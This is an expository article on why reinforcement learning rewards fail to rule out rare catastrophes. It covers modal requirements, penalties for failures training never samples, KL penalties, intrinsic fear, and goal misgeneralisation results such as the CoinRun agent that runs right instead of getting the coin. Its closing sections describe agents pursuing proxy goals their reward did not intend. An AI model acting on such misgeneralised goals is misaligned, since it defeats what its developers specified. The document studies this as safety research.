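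"All conceivable trajectories" includes trajectories that a given environment can't produce. In a tree-shaped environment, where the agent never comes back to an earlier state, a designer can apply any transformation to the returns. But she then has to know the environment in detail, and the same reward would encourage different behaviour in a different environment.

Bowling and colleagues give a simple example of why risk aversion needs memory. An agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 by chance, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If the designer dislikes variance strongly enough, the best plan is to choose the opposite of whatever came first, so that the total is always 1. The agent can follow this plan only if its policy remembers the first reward.

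### Being able to return

The third class, which Skalse and Abate call modal tasks, is the most interesting for safety. "Modal" is a philosophical term for what is possible or necessary, rather than what merely happens. Their main example is "you should always be able to return to the start state". An agent can obey this without ever returning, as long as it remains able to. They also mention an instruction never to enter a state where the agent couldn't receive feedback, which is close to what people mean by keeping an AI system correctable.

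For example, suppose a robot can sort parcels upstairs, or drive down a steep ramp and sort more of them in the basement until its shift ends. It can't climb back up the ramp, but the training building has a working lift. In the customer's building the lift is broken, which the robot can't see from the top of the ramp. Whether the robot stays upstairs or goes down and stays there, its history is the same in both buildings. Any reward based on those histories therefore ranks the two policies the same way in both buildings, even though the requirement allows the basement only in the training building.

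Skalse and Abate handle such cases with a modal reward, which depends on the state, the action and the environment's transition function (a complete description of what each action can lead to). Their Theorem 3 shows that in any single environment, some ordinary reward ranks policies exactly as the modal reward does. This ordinary reward can be constructed by calculating the modal reward's values in that environment and using those values directly. The theorem also shows that no single ordinary reward matches the modal reward's ranking in every environment, unless the modal reward is "vacuous".

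The second part is true almost by definition, because a modal reward counts as vacuous exactly when a single ordinary reward matches it everywhere. The more important question is whether the requirements people care about are vacuous. The basement example shows that "always be able to return" is not vacuous.

A designer who knows the customer's building can penalise going down the ramp. Skalse and Abate reply that this means listing by hand every state from which the agent can get back, whereas reinforcement learning is attractive because it works in environments nobody has mapped. Abel and colleagues report a related result, that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but none that works in both, at least if the reward depends only on the state.

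Modal requirements may also be more robust to simulator errors. If a simulator overstates the margin around unsafe states, an agent trained to stay out of those states may still pass close to them. Training the agent to avoid states from which it could quickly reach an unsafe one leaves some room for error.

Skalse and Abate sketch a method for training such agents, though they did not implement it. The agent learns its main task and also learns how well it could do at a side task. If the agent must preserve a way back, the side task is to reach the start state, and the reward for the main task shrinks to zero if the agent moves somewhere it can't return from. If the agent must keep its distance from danger, the side task is to reach an unsafe state, with a low discount factor such as 0.7, and the agent receives a penalty equal to the value of that task. If entering an unsafe state ends the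 side task, the penalty is 1 for a state one step from danger, 0.7 for a state two steps away, and about 0.24 for a state five steps away.

The method relies on exploration to discover what is possible. If the lift works on every training trip, the agent will learn that it can leave the basement, and it may predict the same in a building where it can't.

### "Never, at any price"

Bowling and colleagues set out exact conditions under which the reward hypothesis holds. They consider preferences between lotteries, which assign a probability to each history. The first four of their five axioms come from the expected utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Completeness means that, for any two lotteries, the designer either prefers one or judges them equally good. Transitivity means that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good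 as C. Independence means that a designer who prefers A to B still does when both are mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportion. Continuity means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some mixture of A and C is as good as B.

Preferences that satisfy these four axioms have a utility function whose average ranks the lotteries correctly. The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, makes the reward Markov. Roughly, it requires that adding the same step before two histories never reverses which one is preferred, though it may shrink the difference between them. The owner of the two doors violates this axiom, because what happened at the front door reverses the preference at the back door.

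An absolute prohibition conflicts with continuity. Someone who accepts no risk of a ruined experiment prefers a slow, safe delivery to a quick one with any chance of ruining the experiment, however small. But that person also prefers a quick delivery with no such risk to the slow one. Continuity requires some probability of ruin at which the quick and slow deliveries are equally good, and here there is none. So no utility function fits these preferences, and neither does any reward, with or without memory.

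A variant of the earlier robot example shows what happens when a designer uses a penalty anyway. This time the robot can't see whether the laboratory door is open, and if it takes the short route when the door is open, it drives in. The long route earns 8. The short route earns 10 if the door is shut and −*C* if it is open, which happens with probability *q*. Its expected return is

10(1 − *q*) − *Cq* = 10 − (10 + *C*)*q*

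This is more than 8 whenever *q* is below 2/(10 + *C*).

| Penalty *C* | The short route is preferred if the door is open on fewer than |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 trip in 505 (about 0.2%) |
| 100,000 | 1 trip in 50,005 |
| 10,000,000 | 1 trip in 5,000,005 |

However large a finite penalty is, the robot will still take a small enough risk of ruining an experiment to earn two more points. An infinite penalty would not help, because every policy with any chance of ruining an experiment would then have an expected return of minus infinity. A neural network that gives every route a positive probability always has some chance of doing so. Training therefore could not favor a network that goes wrong once in a billion trips over one that goes wrong every day.

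One can reasonably object that hardly anyone means "at any price" literally. Taken literally, the rule would make the robot accept a detour of any length to reduce the chance of an accident from one in a trillion to one in two trillion. Speed would matter only when two routes were exactly equally safe, which in practice never happens. A company that estimates *q* at one in 10,000 can choose a penalty above 19,990, and the robot will take the long route. For most purposes a finite penalty is a better policy than an absolute ban, but it depends on the estimate of *q* being roughly right.

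For designers who do want strict priority, *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) studies what happens without continuity. The reward then becomes a list of numbers in order of priority, and an agent compares options on the second number only if they tie on the first. If the robot's first number counts ruined experiments and its second is the ordinary return, the long route is better for every *q* above zero. Shakerinava and colleagues show that optimal policies under such rewards keep many of the convenient properties they have under ordinary ones.

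They also find that optimal policies under limits on average cost do not keep those properties. Such limits conflict with independence, as the parcel robot illustrates. Under the limit of one breakage a day, careful is better than fast. If each is mixed half and half with days at home, careful averages 2.5 parcels and no breakages, while fast averages 10 parcels and 0.55 breakages. Both mixtures are within the limit, so the mixture with fast is better. Bowling and colleagues construct a similar reversal.

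A penalty on variance can cause the same kind of reversal. With a penalty of 3 per unit of variance, a certain return of 1 is better than a certain 0. But a coin toss between 1 and 0 scores 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, so it is worse than a certain 0. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* notes that independence excludes risk-sensitive objectives.

### What richer formalisms add

*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 formalisms for specifying an objective. One formalism can express another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can.

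No practical formalism is the most expressive. Subramani and colleagues prove, for example, that each of five formalisms can express something the other four cannot. One applies a function to the expected return, so the designer can ask for a return close to some target. Another uses the long-run average reward per step. A third, regularised reinforcement learning, also scores the probabilities that a policy gives to its actions, so the designer can ask for randomness. In a fourth, linear temporal logic, the designer writes a formula such as "never enter the laboratory", which is true or false of a whole trajectory, and a policy's score is the probability that the formula is true.

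The fifth is the reward machine, which adds a small memory to the reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) gives an example in which an agent receives a reward of 1 for bringing gold to a market and 1.1 for bringing platinum, but nothing if it steps on a trap. For the night robot, the machine only has to store whether the front door is locked. It can then give a reward of 1 at the back door if exactly one door ends up unlocked. However, ordinary reward machines have a fixed number of memory states. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) points out that this makes them unsuitable for tasks that involve counting. They could not express a requirement that an agent bring back as many chemical containers as it took out, with no upper limit on the number.

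Some of the 17 formalisms can express everything that the ones below them can, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that nobody can optimise the more expressive ones in general.

### The case for reward

Several of these examples look less serious if the reward may depend on history. Bowling and colleagues note that the first four axioms are then enough. The reward for a step is simply the change in utility that it brings about:

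*r*(*t*; *h*) = *u*(*h* · *t*) − *u*(*h*)

Here *h* is the history so far and *h* · *t* is that history with step *t* added. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, so maximising their sum maximises what the designer wants.

A language model's state includes all the text so far, so a Markov reward can express a rule like "exactly one unlocked door" within a single answer. In other settings, the number of possible histories grows very quickly with their length, and Bowling and colleagues concede that a bounded agent or observer may not be able to compute the reward.

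The designer can also base the reward on things that the agent doesn't observe. If the scoring program receives the lift's status as input, it can penalise going down the ramp when the lift is broken. The basement is then no longer a counterexample, but this method requires somebody to check the lift.

Another defence is that designers may not need a complete ranking of policies. Appendix B of Skalse and Abate's paper shows that a Markov reward is easy to write if the task is a single policy that always takes the same action in the same state. The agent gets 0 for the action that policy would take and −1 for any other. More generally, a set of policies is the optimal set for some reward if it consists of all the policies that take only approved actions in each state. The door requirement fails this test because each action is acceptable at each door, and only the combination matters. A requirement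 to play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability also fails, because always playing rock would be just as good under any reward that made the mixture optimal.

The appendix's recipe can always make a chosen policy optimal. It makes that policy the only optimal one if the policy visits every state, or if "optimal" means optimal from every state rather than from the start. This is consistent with Alice's example from the previous section, in which no reward could make her chosen policy better than one that differed only in an unreachable state. The recipe gives her policy a return of 0, which is the highest possible, so her policy is optimal. The other policy also gets 0, because it never enters the state where it would misbehave and receive the −1.

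### Two separate limits

The night robot's two doors therefore pose a different kind of problem from the laboratory door. The night robot passes both doors on every shift, so training can score what it does every time, but no Markov reward can express what its owner wants. In the original laboratory story, where the robot can see the door, an ordinary Markov reward already expresses what the robot's makers want, but training never applies it.

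A richer reward can solve the night robot's problem but not the laboratory's. Judging by their definitions, 15 of the 17 formalisms score a policy by the trajectories it produces, its visit frequencies, or its action probabilities in the states it visits. The short-and-wait and short-and-enter policies match on all of these during training, so they tie under all 15. Giving safety strict priority doesn't break the tie, because neither policy ruins an experiment in training and both earn 10.

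The two exceptions are formalisms in which the designer ranks or scores whole policies directly, rather than by their behaviour in the training environment. The designer can therefore rank short-and-wait above short-and-enter. But to apply that ranking to a trained network, the designer would first have to find out which of the two policies the network has learned, and its behaviour in a corridor with a closed door does not show which.

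## What can a penalty teach if its event is never sampled?

A penalty has no direct effect on training if the penalized event never appears in the collected episodes. The event's probability can still change as a side effect of updates from other events, but that change is the same whether the event is catastrophic or harmless. If the reward is suitable, the objective already ranks the unsampled failure correctly, and training lacks only an episode in which the failure occurs.

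### The policy gradient

Most reinforcement learning for language models uses some version of the policy gradient. Let θ stand for the policy's parameters and *J*(θ) for the expected return, which is again the sum of *P*(τ | θ) · *R*(τ) over all trajectories. The gradient ∇*J*(θ) is a list of numbers, one for each parameter, that gives the rate at which the expected return rises as that parameter increases. Training repeatedly moves the parameters a small step in this direction. The return of a given trajectory doesn't depend on the parameters, but its probability does, so

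∇*J*(θ) = Σ ∇*P*(τ | θ) · *R*(τ)

To estimate this from samples, we need to write it as an average. The gradient of log *P* is ∇*P* divided by *P*, so we can replace ∇*P* with *P* · ∇ log *P*:

∇*J*(θ) = Σ *P*(τ | θ) · *R*(τ) · ∇ log *P*(τ | θ)

This is an average over the trajectories that the policy produces, which means that samples can estimate it. The last factor is also easy to compute. The logarithm turns the product of environment and policy factors into a sum, and the environment factors drop out because they don't depend on θ:

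∇ log *P*(τ | θ) = Σ ∇ log π(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ)

Training collects *N* trajectories and uses the estimate

(1/*N*) · Σ (*R*(τᵢ) − *b*) · ∇ log *P*(τᵢ | θ)

The baseline *b* is usually an average return, and *Rᵢ* − *b* is called the advantage. Subtracting a baseline makes the gradient estimate less noisy and keeps it correct on average, so *Sparsity Curse* (2026) includes one in its account of the method. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) states that the reward "weights a direction that makes the sampled response more likely".

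The estimate has *N* terms, one for each collected trajectory. If a failure isn't among them, its return appears nowhere in the sum. A programmer could change the penalty from 10 to 10 million and, with the same random draws, get exactly the same update. (There is one exception. Some methods use a second network to predict the baseline, and if the failure occurred earlier in training, that network's predictions may still reflect it.)

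The estimate is still correct on average. If an action has a probability of 0.001 and a penalty of 1000, about 999 in 1000 single-episode updates don't include the penalty, and the other one pushes very strongly against the action. But a run that ends before the thousandth update may never get that push.

Some algorithms also shrink a penalty's effect when its event is sampled. *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard version of GRPO as dividing each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. If seven attempts earn 0 and the eighth earns −10, the eighth gets a weight of about −2.6. A reward of −1000 would make both the advantage and the standard deviation a hundred times larger, so the weight would still be about −2.6.

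### An email assistant with three actions

Suppose an email assistant can reply to a message (probability 0.6), ask the sender a question (0.399) or forward the message to the whole company (0.001). The policy is a softmax, in which each action has an adjustable score called a logit, and its probability is proportional to *e* raised to that score. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (Peng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) gives the gradient for this case. When the assistant takes an action, the gradient of that action's log-probability is 1 − *p* with respect to its own logit and −*p* with respect to every other logit, where *p* is the current probability of the action the logit belongs to.

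If the assistant replies and the advantage is +1, an update with step size 1 changes the three logits by +0.4, −0.399 and −0.001. If the advantage is −1, all three signs reverse.

| Action | Before | Reply sampled, advantage +1 | Reply sampled, advantage −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | 0.6 | 0.769 | 0.403 |
| Ask | 0.399 | 0.230 | 0.596 |
| Forward to everyone | 0.001 | 0.00086 | 0.00100 |

In the first case, forwarding becomes about 14 percent less likely. Its own logit hardly changes, and it loses probability mainly because replying has gained some and the probabilities must add up to 1. In the second case, almost all the probability taken from replying goes to asking. Neither calculation depends on how harmful forwarding is. If forwarding were replaced by adding a polite greeting, that action's probability would change by the same amount.

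Sampling the failure once lowers its probability far more than rewarding a reply does. If the assistant forwards a message once and the advantage is −1, the probability of forwarding falls to about 0.00022. Ten rewarded replies in a row lower it only to about 0.00042. The reductions shrink from 14 percent of the remaining probability for the first reply to about 4 percent for the tenth, because replying is by then so likely that another reward changes the probabilities little.

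In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) found a similar slowdown in a real but tiny experiment. They trained the small language model DistilGPT2 to complete "This man is a" in at most two tokens, with a toxicity classifier supplying the reward. Because the answers were so short, they could calculate the total probability of a bad output exactly instead of estimating it from samples. Two standard algorithms cut this probability quickly at first, then made little further progress because the improved model produced fewer bad outputs to penalise. A variant that deliberately sampled bad outputs kept lowering the probability, with almost no loss of average reward.

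When an update uses several samples, their combined result determines whether it raises or lowers the logits of unsampled actions. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) analyse a single simplified update and call this result the batch's "mood". It is the sum of the sampled rewards, weighted by the actions' probabilities. The update lowers the logits of all unsampled actions if the sum is positive and raises them if it is negative, with each logit changing in proportion to the action's existing probability.

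A penalty for one mistake therefore tends to strengthen whatever else the model was already likely to do. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, consider this an advantage. They trained two models on mathematics problems using only penalties for wrong answers, and the models improved because the freed probability went to alternatives that were already plausible and often right. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) proves that a stronger penalty usually concentrates the remaining probability on fewer alternatives. In the email example, penalising a reply reduces forwarding's share of the probability outside replying from 0.25 percent to about 0.17 percent. The effect helps if the likely alternative is good, but if it is another kind of failure, penalising the first failure can promote the second.

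### Unsampled answers in real training runs

Most of the evidence from larger models concerns correct answers, because researchers worry that training makes models lose them. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning, drawing up to thousands of answers to each question. One trained model, ProRL-1.5B-v2, solved 48 questions that its starting model never had, but failed 175 that the starting model had solved. On a leg-counting task, another version of the model was right on its first attempt 28 percent of the time, up from 4 percent before training. When both models had 1,024 attempts at each question, the starting model solved 40 percent of the questions and the trained one solved 30 percent.

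Wu and colleagues also measured the models' perplexity on correct reasoning written by other AI systems. Perplexity is higher when a model assigns a text a lower probability. On one competition's problems that neither model solved, perplexity on reasoning by Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 8.76 to 14.91 after training. On some problems that only the trained model solved, perplexity fell. Training thus raised or lowered the probability of texts that the model was very unlikely to have produced itself.

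If correct answers can become less likely in this way without anyone penalising them, harmful answers presumably can too. This may partly explain why ordinary training improves models' behaviour in ways that nobody specifically rewarded. But a developer can't rely on it to prevent a particular failure, because the reward assigned to that failure doesn't affect how its probability changes.

### Which outputs attract probability

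Sampling is only part of the difficulty. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study an idealised policy gradient that uses exact gradients, so that every possible output contributes to every update. In their simplest case, the logit of an output *y* changes at the rate

π(*y*) · (*r*(*y*) − *V*)

where *V* is the current expected reward. An output's logit rises only if its reward is above average, and the rate is proportional to the probability it already has.

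Rewards in this analysis lie between −1 and 1, so the second factor is never larger than 2. If an output has a probability of one in a million and the worst possible reward, its logit falls by at most 0.000002 per unit of training time. After 1,000 units, the bad reward has reduced the output's probability by at most about 0.2 percent. A penalty of 1000 would have a much larger effect under exact gradients, but in practice GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which removes most of that increase.

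Shang and colleagues also prove, more generally, that if two reward functions differ only on outputs that were very unlikely at the start, training on either one leads to nearly the same policy, at least for a limited time. The guarantee is conservative. When the features (the numbers their model uses to describe each output) have length 1, extending the guarantee by one unit of training time requires those outputs to be about 22,000 times less likely at the start.

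They call wrong rewards for such outputs "benign" because the errors barely affect the average result. This is reasonable for a mathematics tutor, where a wrong score for a very rare answer does little harm, but less so for catastrophic outputs. "Nearly the same" here means that the probability of any set of outputs differs only slightly between the two policies. Two policies can meet this standard even when one fails once in a million answers and the other once in a billion. In the high-stakes settings that Ziegler and colleagues describe, that difference could matter more than everything else the training achieves.

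Probability taken from penalized outputs can go to a mediocre output instead of the best one. In one experiment, the best output earned 1, a mediocre one earned 0.8 and all others earned −1. When the mediocre output started out much more likely than the best one, the policy concentrated on the mediocre output and stalled there. The rarer the best output was initially, the longer the stall lasted, and the researchers' main theorem shows that it can be arbitrarily long. When they falsely gave the mediocre output a reward of −1, the policy went straight to the best one.

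For example, suppose an assistant receives a suspicious email. Alerting the security team is safest and earns a reward of 1, but the assistant almost never does it. It often ignores such emails, which is adequate and earns 0.8. Training may then settle on ignoring them. Shang and colleagues found something similar when they trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to follow two formatting instructions at once, with half a point for each. When the model initially followed one instruction much more often than the other, it could end up learning only the easier one.

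The theorems assume a single prompt and a policy much simpler than a neural network. They do allow outputs to share features, so an unlikely output can gain probability because it resembles high-reward outputs, even if its own reward is low.

### How rare a failure can training miss?

If each of *N* independent episodes has probability *p* of failure, the chance of seeing no failure is (1 − *p*)ᴺ (see the first section).

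| Probability of failure | None in 10,000 episodes | None in 100,000 | None in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | 0.005% | practically 0 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% |

If *N* episodes contain no failures, the same calculation gives an upper bound on the failure rate *p*. Setting (1 − *p*)ᴺ equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives about 3/*N*, the usual 95 percent bound. After 100,000 episodes without a failure, the true rate could still be 3 in 100,000. At that rate, a chatbot that answers a million queries a day would fail about thirty times a day. Developers would need about three billion episodes without a failure to lower the bound to one in a billion.

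Even this bound is too optimistic for a training run, because it holds only if the same policy produced all the episodes. The policy changes during training, so an early version's clean episodes are weak evidence about the final version.

A model can give no catastrophic answers during training and then give one in use, even if it can't distinguish training from use. Suppose developers train a model on *N* answers and then use it for 10*N* more, with all the questions drawn at random from the same pool. A policy that gives a catastrophic answer with probability 1/(10*N*) has about a 90 percent chance of giving none in training and about a 63 percent chance of giving at least one in use.

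The groups that produce the updates are also small. Plyusov and colleagues calculate how often a group contains both successes and failures, so that the model changes, but misses some rare kind of correct answer. The same reasoning works for rare bad answers. Suppose replying earns 1 and the other two actions earn less, and training draws eight attempts per message. The chance that a group contains both replies and questions but no forwarding is

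0.999⁸ − 0.6⁸ − 0.399⁸ ≈ 0.97

So about 97 percent of groups change the policy without including the third action.

Sampling more attempts per prompt helps up to a point. Liu and colleagues raised the number from 16 to 512, mainly to improve performance on mathematics and other reasoning tasks. A group of 512 attempts has about a 40 percent chance of including an action with a probability of 0.001, compared with 1.6 percent for a group of 16. For a one-in-a-million action, the chance with 512 attempts is still only 0.05 percent.

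### Data from other policies

If the current policy doesn't produce the failure, developers might use records from another policy that did. For example, an old version of the email assistant may have forwarded messages regularly. Its records don't reflect how often the new version would forward messages, but a standard method called importance weighting corrects for this. It multiplies each recorded result by the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one.

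Suppose the old version forwarded 10 percent of messages and the new one forwards 0.1 percent. Each recorded forwarding gets a weight of 0.01, so a penalty of 1000 counts as 10. A tenth of the records contain a forwarding, so the penalty lowers the average by 1. This is correct, because the new version would receive the penalty of 1000 with a probability of 0.001, which also lowers the average by 1.

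Importance weighting needs coverage, meaning the old policy must have given a positive probability to everything the new one might do. If the old policy never forwarded a message, there is no record of forwarding to reweight, and the estimate leaves out the penalty however many other records there are. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) notes that policy gradient updates also can't change a token's probability if it is exactly zero.

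A tiny positive probability satisfies the definition but helps little in practice. Suppose the old version forwarded one message in a million, and the company has 100,000 records. There is a 90 percent chance that none of them shows a forwarded message, and then the estimate misses the penalty. If one record does, it gets a weight of 1000 and lowers the estimated average by 10, which is ten times the correct amount.

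Even with perfect coverage, importance weighting can only recover the correct gradient, which is small for an unlikely action. If the current policy gives disastrous actions a probability of one in a billion, each record of such an action gets a tiny weight, even if there are thousands of these records. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a separate term to the training objective that directly reduces the probability of bad outputs, and trained a second network to generate such outputs. Using the extra term with reweighted samples from the model itself worked less well in their larger tests, because the model produced fewer bad outputs to reweight as it improved. They see the same limit in training on a fixed set of preference comparisons, which may not teach a model to avoid outputs missing from the set.

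### The pull of the starting model

Reinforcement learning for a language model usually begins from a model that has already learned to predict a very large body of text (pretraining) and often to imitate good answers as well. The usual penalty for drifting too far from this model is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and training then tries to raise

expected reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π₀) over the outputs of π. It is zero if the two models are identical and grows as π produces more outputs that are unlikely under π₀.

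The policy that maximises this quantity has a simple form:

π(*y*) ∝ π₀(*y*) · *e*^(*r*(*y*)/β)

The ideal probability of each output is its probability under the starting model, multiplied by a factor that depends on the reward and rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the starting model has the email assistant's original probabilities, β is 1, replying earns a reward of 1 and asking earns 0. If forwarding also earns 0, its ideal probability is about 0.0005. If forwarding earns −10, its ideal probability is about 0.00000002.

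The penalised objective therefore distinguishes a harmless third action from a harmful one. Training from samples can't distinguish them if the third action never comes up, because the samples don't include its reward. If the network treats unsampled actions separately, a failure that reinforcement learning never samples keeps roughly the same odds relative to other unsampled actions as it had in the starting model. This is desirable if the starting model was trustworthy, but not if it had learned the failure from its training text.

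The KL penalty also does little to stop rare failures from becoming more common. If the probability of forwarding rises from one in a million to one in a thousand and nothing else changes, the KL divergence is only about 0.006. In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues used a penalty strength of 0.2 and rewards that ranged from about −7 to 7. At that strength, this thousandfold increase would lower the reward by about 0.001 points. A model can therefore stay close to its starting point on average while becoming much more dangerous in rare cases.

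### Forgetting a danger

A penalty can also lose its effect after it has worked. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, studied agents that learn to avoid a catastrophe and then forget what they learned. Once the agent avoids the catastrophe, new training data no longer contains it. The same network parameters determine the agent's behaviour in every situation, so updates from ordinary situations can overwrite what it learned about the dangerous one. The agent then returns to the dangerous behaviour, suffers the catastrophe again and relearns to avoid it. Storing a separate value for every state would prevent this, but large environments have too many states to do so.

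Their agents were deep Q-networks (DQNs), which do not learn by policy gradient. A DQN predicts the future return of each action and usually picks the action with the highest prediction. It trains on a buffer of past experiences, so a penalty can keep affecting training for some time after the event. But the buffer is finite, and Lipton and colleagues argue that even a large penalty stops discouraging the catastrophe once the relevant experiences have left the buffer.

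In Adventure Seeker, their simplest environment, a player moves left or right on a hill, with some random slippage. She earns more the higher she stands, but falls off if she goes too far in either direction. The solution is to climb to a safe height and turn back whenever she gets too close to the edge. An ordinary DQN quickly learned to do this, but with further training it ended up always moving right and kept falling off.

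Their remedy, intrinsic fear, adds a second network that predicts whether a catastrophe is near. Whenever a catastrophe occurs, the algorithm stores the last few states before it in a permanent danger buffer, and it stores earlier states in a safe buffer. The second network trains on equal numbers from each, so it continues to see dangerous examples however rare they have become. The DQN's target for each action is then reduced by

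λ · *F*(*s*′)

where *F*(*s*′) is the predicted probability that the next state leads to a catastrophe soon, and λ sets the strength of the fear. Lipton and colleagues prove that if the best policy enters the danger zone with a probability of at most ε, and ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1, a perfect fear network lowers the average reward by at most λε.

In Adventure Seeker, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs. The method also greatly reduced failures in Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, but only after the researchers widened the danger zone from five moves before a failure to twenty. With five, the fear network detected danger too late to save the pole.

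The results on three Atari games were more mixed. The agents with fear earned more reward in all three, and in *Asteroids* they also lost fewer lives. In *Freeway*, where a chicken must cross a busy road, an ordinary DQN scored nothing in several thousand episodes, while the one with fear learned to cross. In *Seaquest*, both kinds of agent lost lives at about the same rate. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the agent with fear may have accepted more deaths in exchange for points, as one would expect when fear is only another finite penalty.

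Forgetting may not be the whole explanation either. The researchers also tried replaying catastrophic states more often to an ordinary DQN, which should have helped if the agent had merely forgotten them, but the agent's performance did not improve. They conclude that the agent needs a warning zone around the catastrophe. A penalty only at the catastrophe itself may come too late to be useful, especially if the reward keeps increasing up to that point.

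With intrinsic fear, someone has to recognise a catastrophe only after it has happened, which is much easier than listing every dangerous state in advance. But at least one catastrophe must happen during training, because until then the danger buffer is empty and the fear network has no examples of danger to learn from.

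## What decides behaviour in situations that training never produced?

In a situation that didn't occur during training, a model acts on parameters that training adjusted for other situations. How those adjustments carry over depends on the learning method's inductive bias, which is its tendency to prefer one policy over another when both fit the training data equally well. Experiments have found that this bias can make a failure more or less likely even if the failure never occurred during training, but researchers can't yet reliably predict which effect to expect.

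### How an update spreads

A neural network uses the same parameters in every state, so, as with the forgetting in the previous section, an update in one state can change behaviour in another. Suppose training samples action *a* in state *s* with advantage *A* and takes a step of size η. The log-probability of some action *b* in a different state *s*′ then changes by approximately

η · *A* · [ ∇ log π(*a* | *s*) · ∇ log π(*b* | *s*′) ]

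The bracket multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds the products. The result is positive if changing the parameters to make one action more likely also makes the other more likely, and negative if it makes the other less likely. It is zero if the two actions depend on different parameters.

For example, suppose the delivery robot's training building has a wet patch of floor with a flashing light beside it, and the customer's laboratory has the same kind of light above its door. The policy has one weight each for a flashing light, a wet floor and an open door. It adds the weights for the features the robot detects to get *z*, and the robot waits with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)). All three weights start at zero, so at first the robot waits half the time everywhere.

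If the robot waits at the wet floor and the advantage is +1, an update with step size 1 raises the weights for the light and the wet floor by 0.5 each. The weight for an open door stays at zero, but the higher weight for the light raises the probability of waiting at the laboratory from 50 to 62 percent. If the company had instead rewarded the robot for driving across the wet floor, that probability would have fallen to 38 percent. Training did not produce an open laboratory door or apply the penalty for entering in either case.

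A real network forms its own features rather than being given a list like this one, and several things influence which features it forms and relies on. A language model starts reinforcement learning with features it developed during pretraining, while learning to predict text. The architecture, meaning the network's layout, makes some patterns easier to represent than others. The optimiser, which turns gradients into parameter changes, may reach one solution long before another that fits just as well. Developers can also add explicit regularisers, such as the KL penalty from the previous section or an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for keeping several actions likely. The order of training matters too, because each stage builds on the features from the previous one.

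### Fifty networks with the same score

Behaviour in situations that training never produced depends partly on chance. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on new data from the same distribution as the training data. To see how much such models differ on other data, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed, and tested them on ordinary photographs and on artificially corrupted ones.

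| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Brightness altered | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Contrast altered | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

The networks' scores varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A network's score on ordinary images did not usefully predict its score on pixelated ones, so a developer who picked the network with the best ordinary score would not have got better results on pixelated images.

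The table also shows that all 50 networks did badly on pixelated images, and the fall from 76 to 20 percent is far larger than the differences between networks. The factors the runs shared, including their data, architecture and optimiser, mattered much more than the random seed.

D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to detect eye disease from photographs of the retina. Two of them had nearly identical calibration (the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies) for the four types of camera in the training data, but clearly different calibration for a fifth type that was not in the data. These experiments used labelled examples instead of rewards, but the difficulty is the same as with the robot at the laboratory door.

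### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known reinforcement learning example. The agent plays CoinRun, a simple video game in which it starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin, which ends the episode. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agent trained on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps and became good at reaching the coin.

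The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, where an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue something other than what the reward was for. The reward function was correct throughout, but "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every training level, like short-and-wait and short-and-enter.

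The agent missed the coin less often than it would have if the coin had been invisible, so it may not have ignored the coin completely. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. But the critic, the part of the network that predicts future reward, gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall. The critic and the part that chooses actions had trained together on the same rewards but learned different substitutes for the coin.

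In another experiment, an agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze. Later, given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 cases, so it had generalised by colour rather than shape, although the training reward did not favour colour. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents tend to learn substitutes for the intended goal that are simpler or come up more often. For example, one agent needed keys to open chests and was trained in mazes where keys were scarce. It later kept collecting keys when it had more than it could use.

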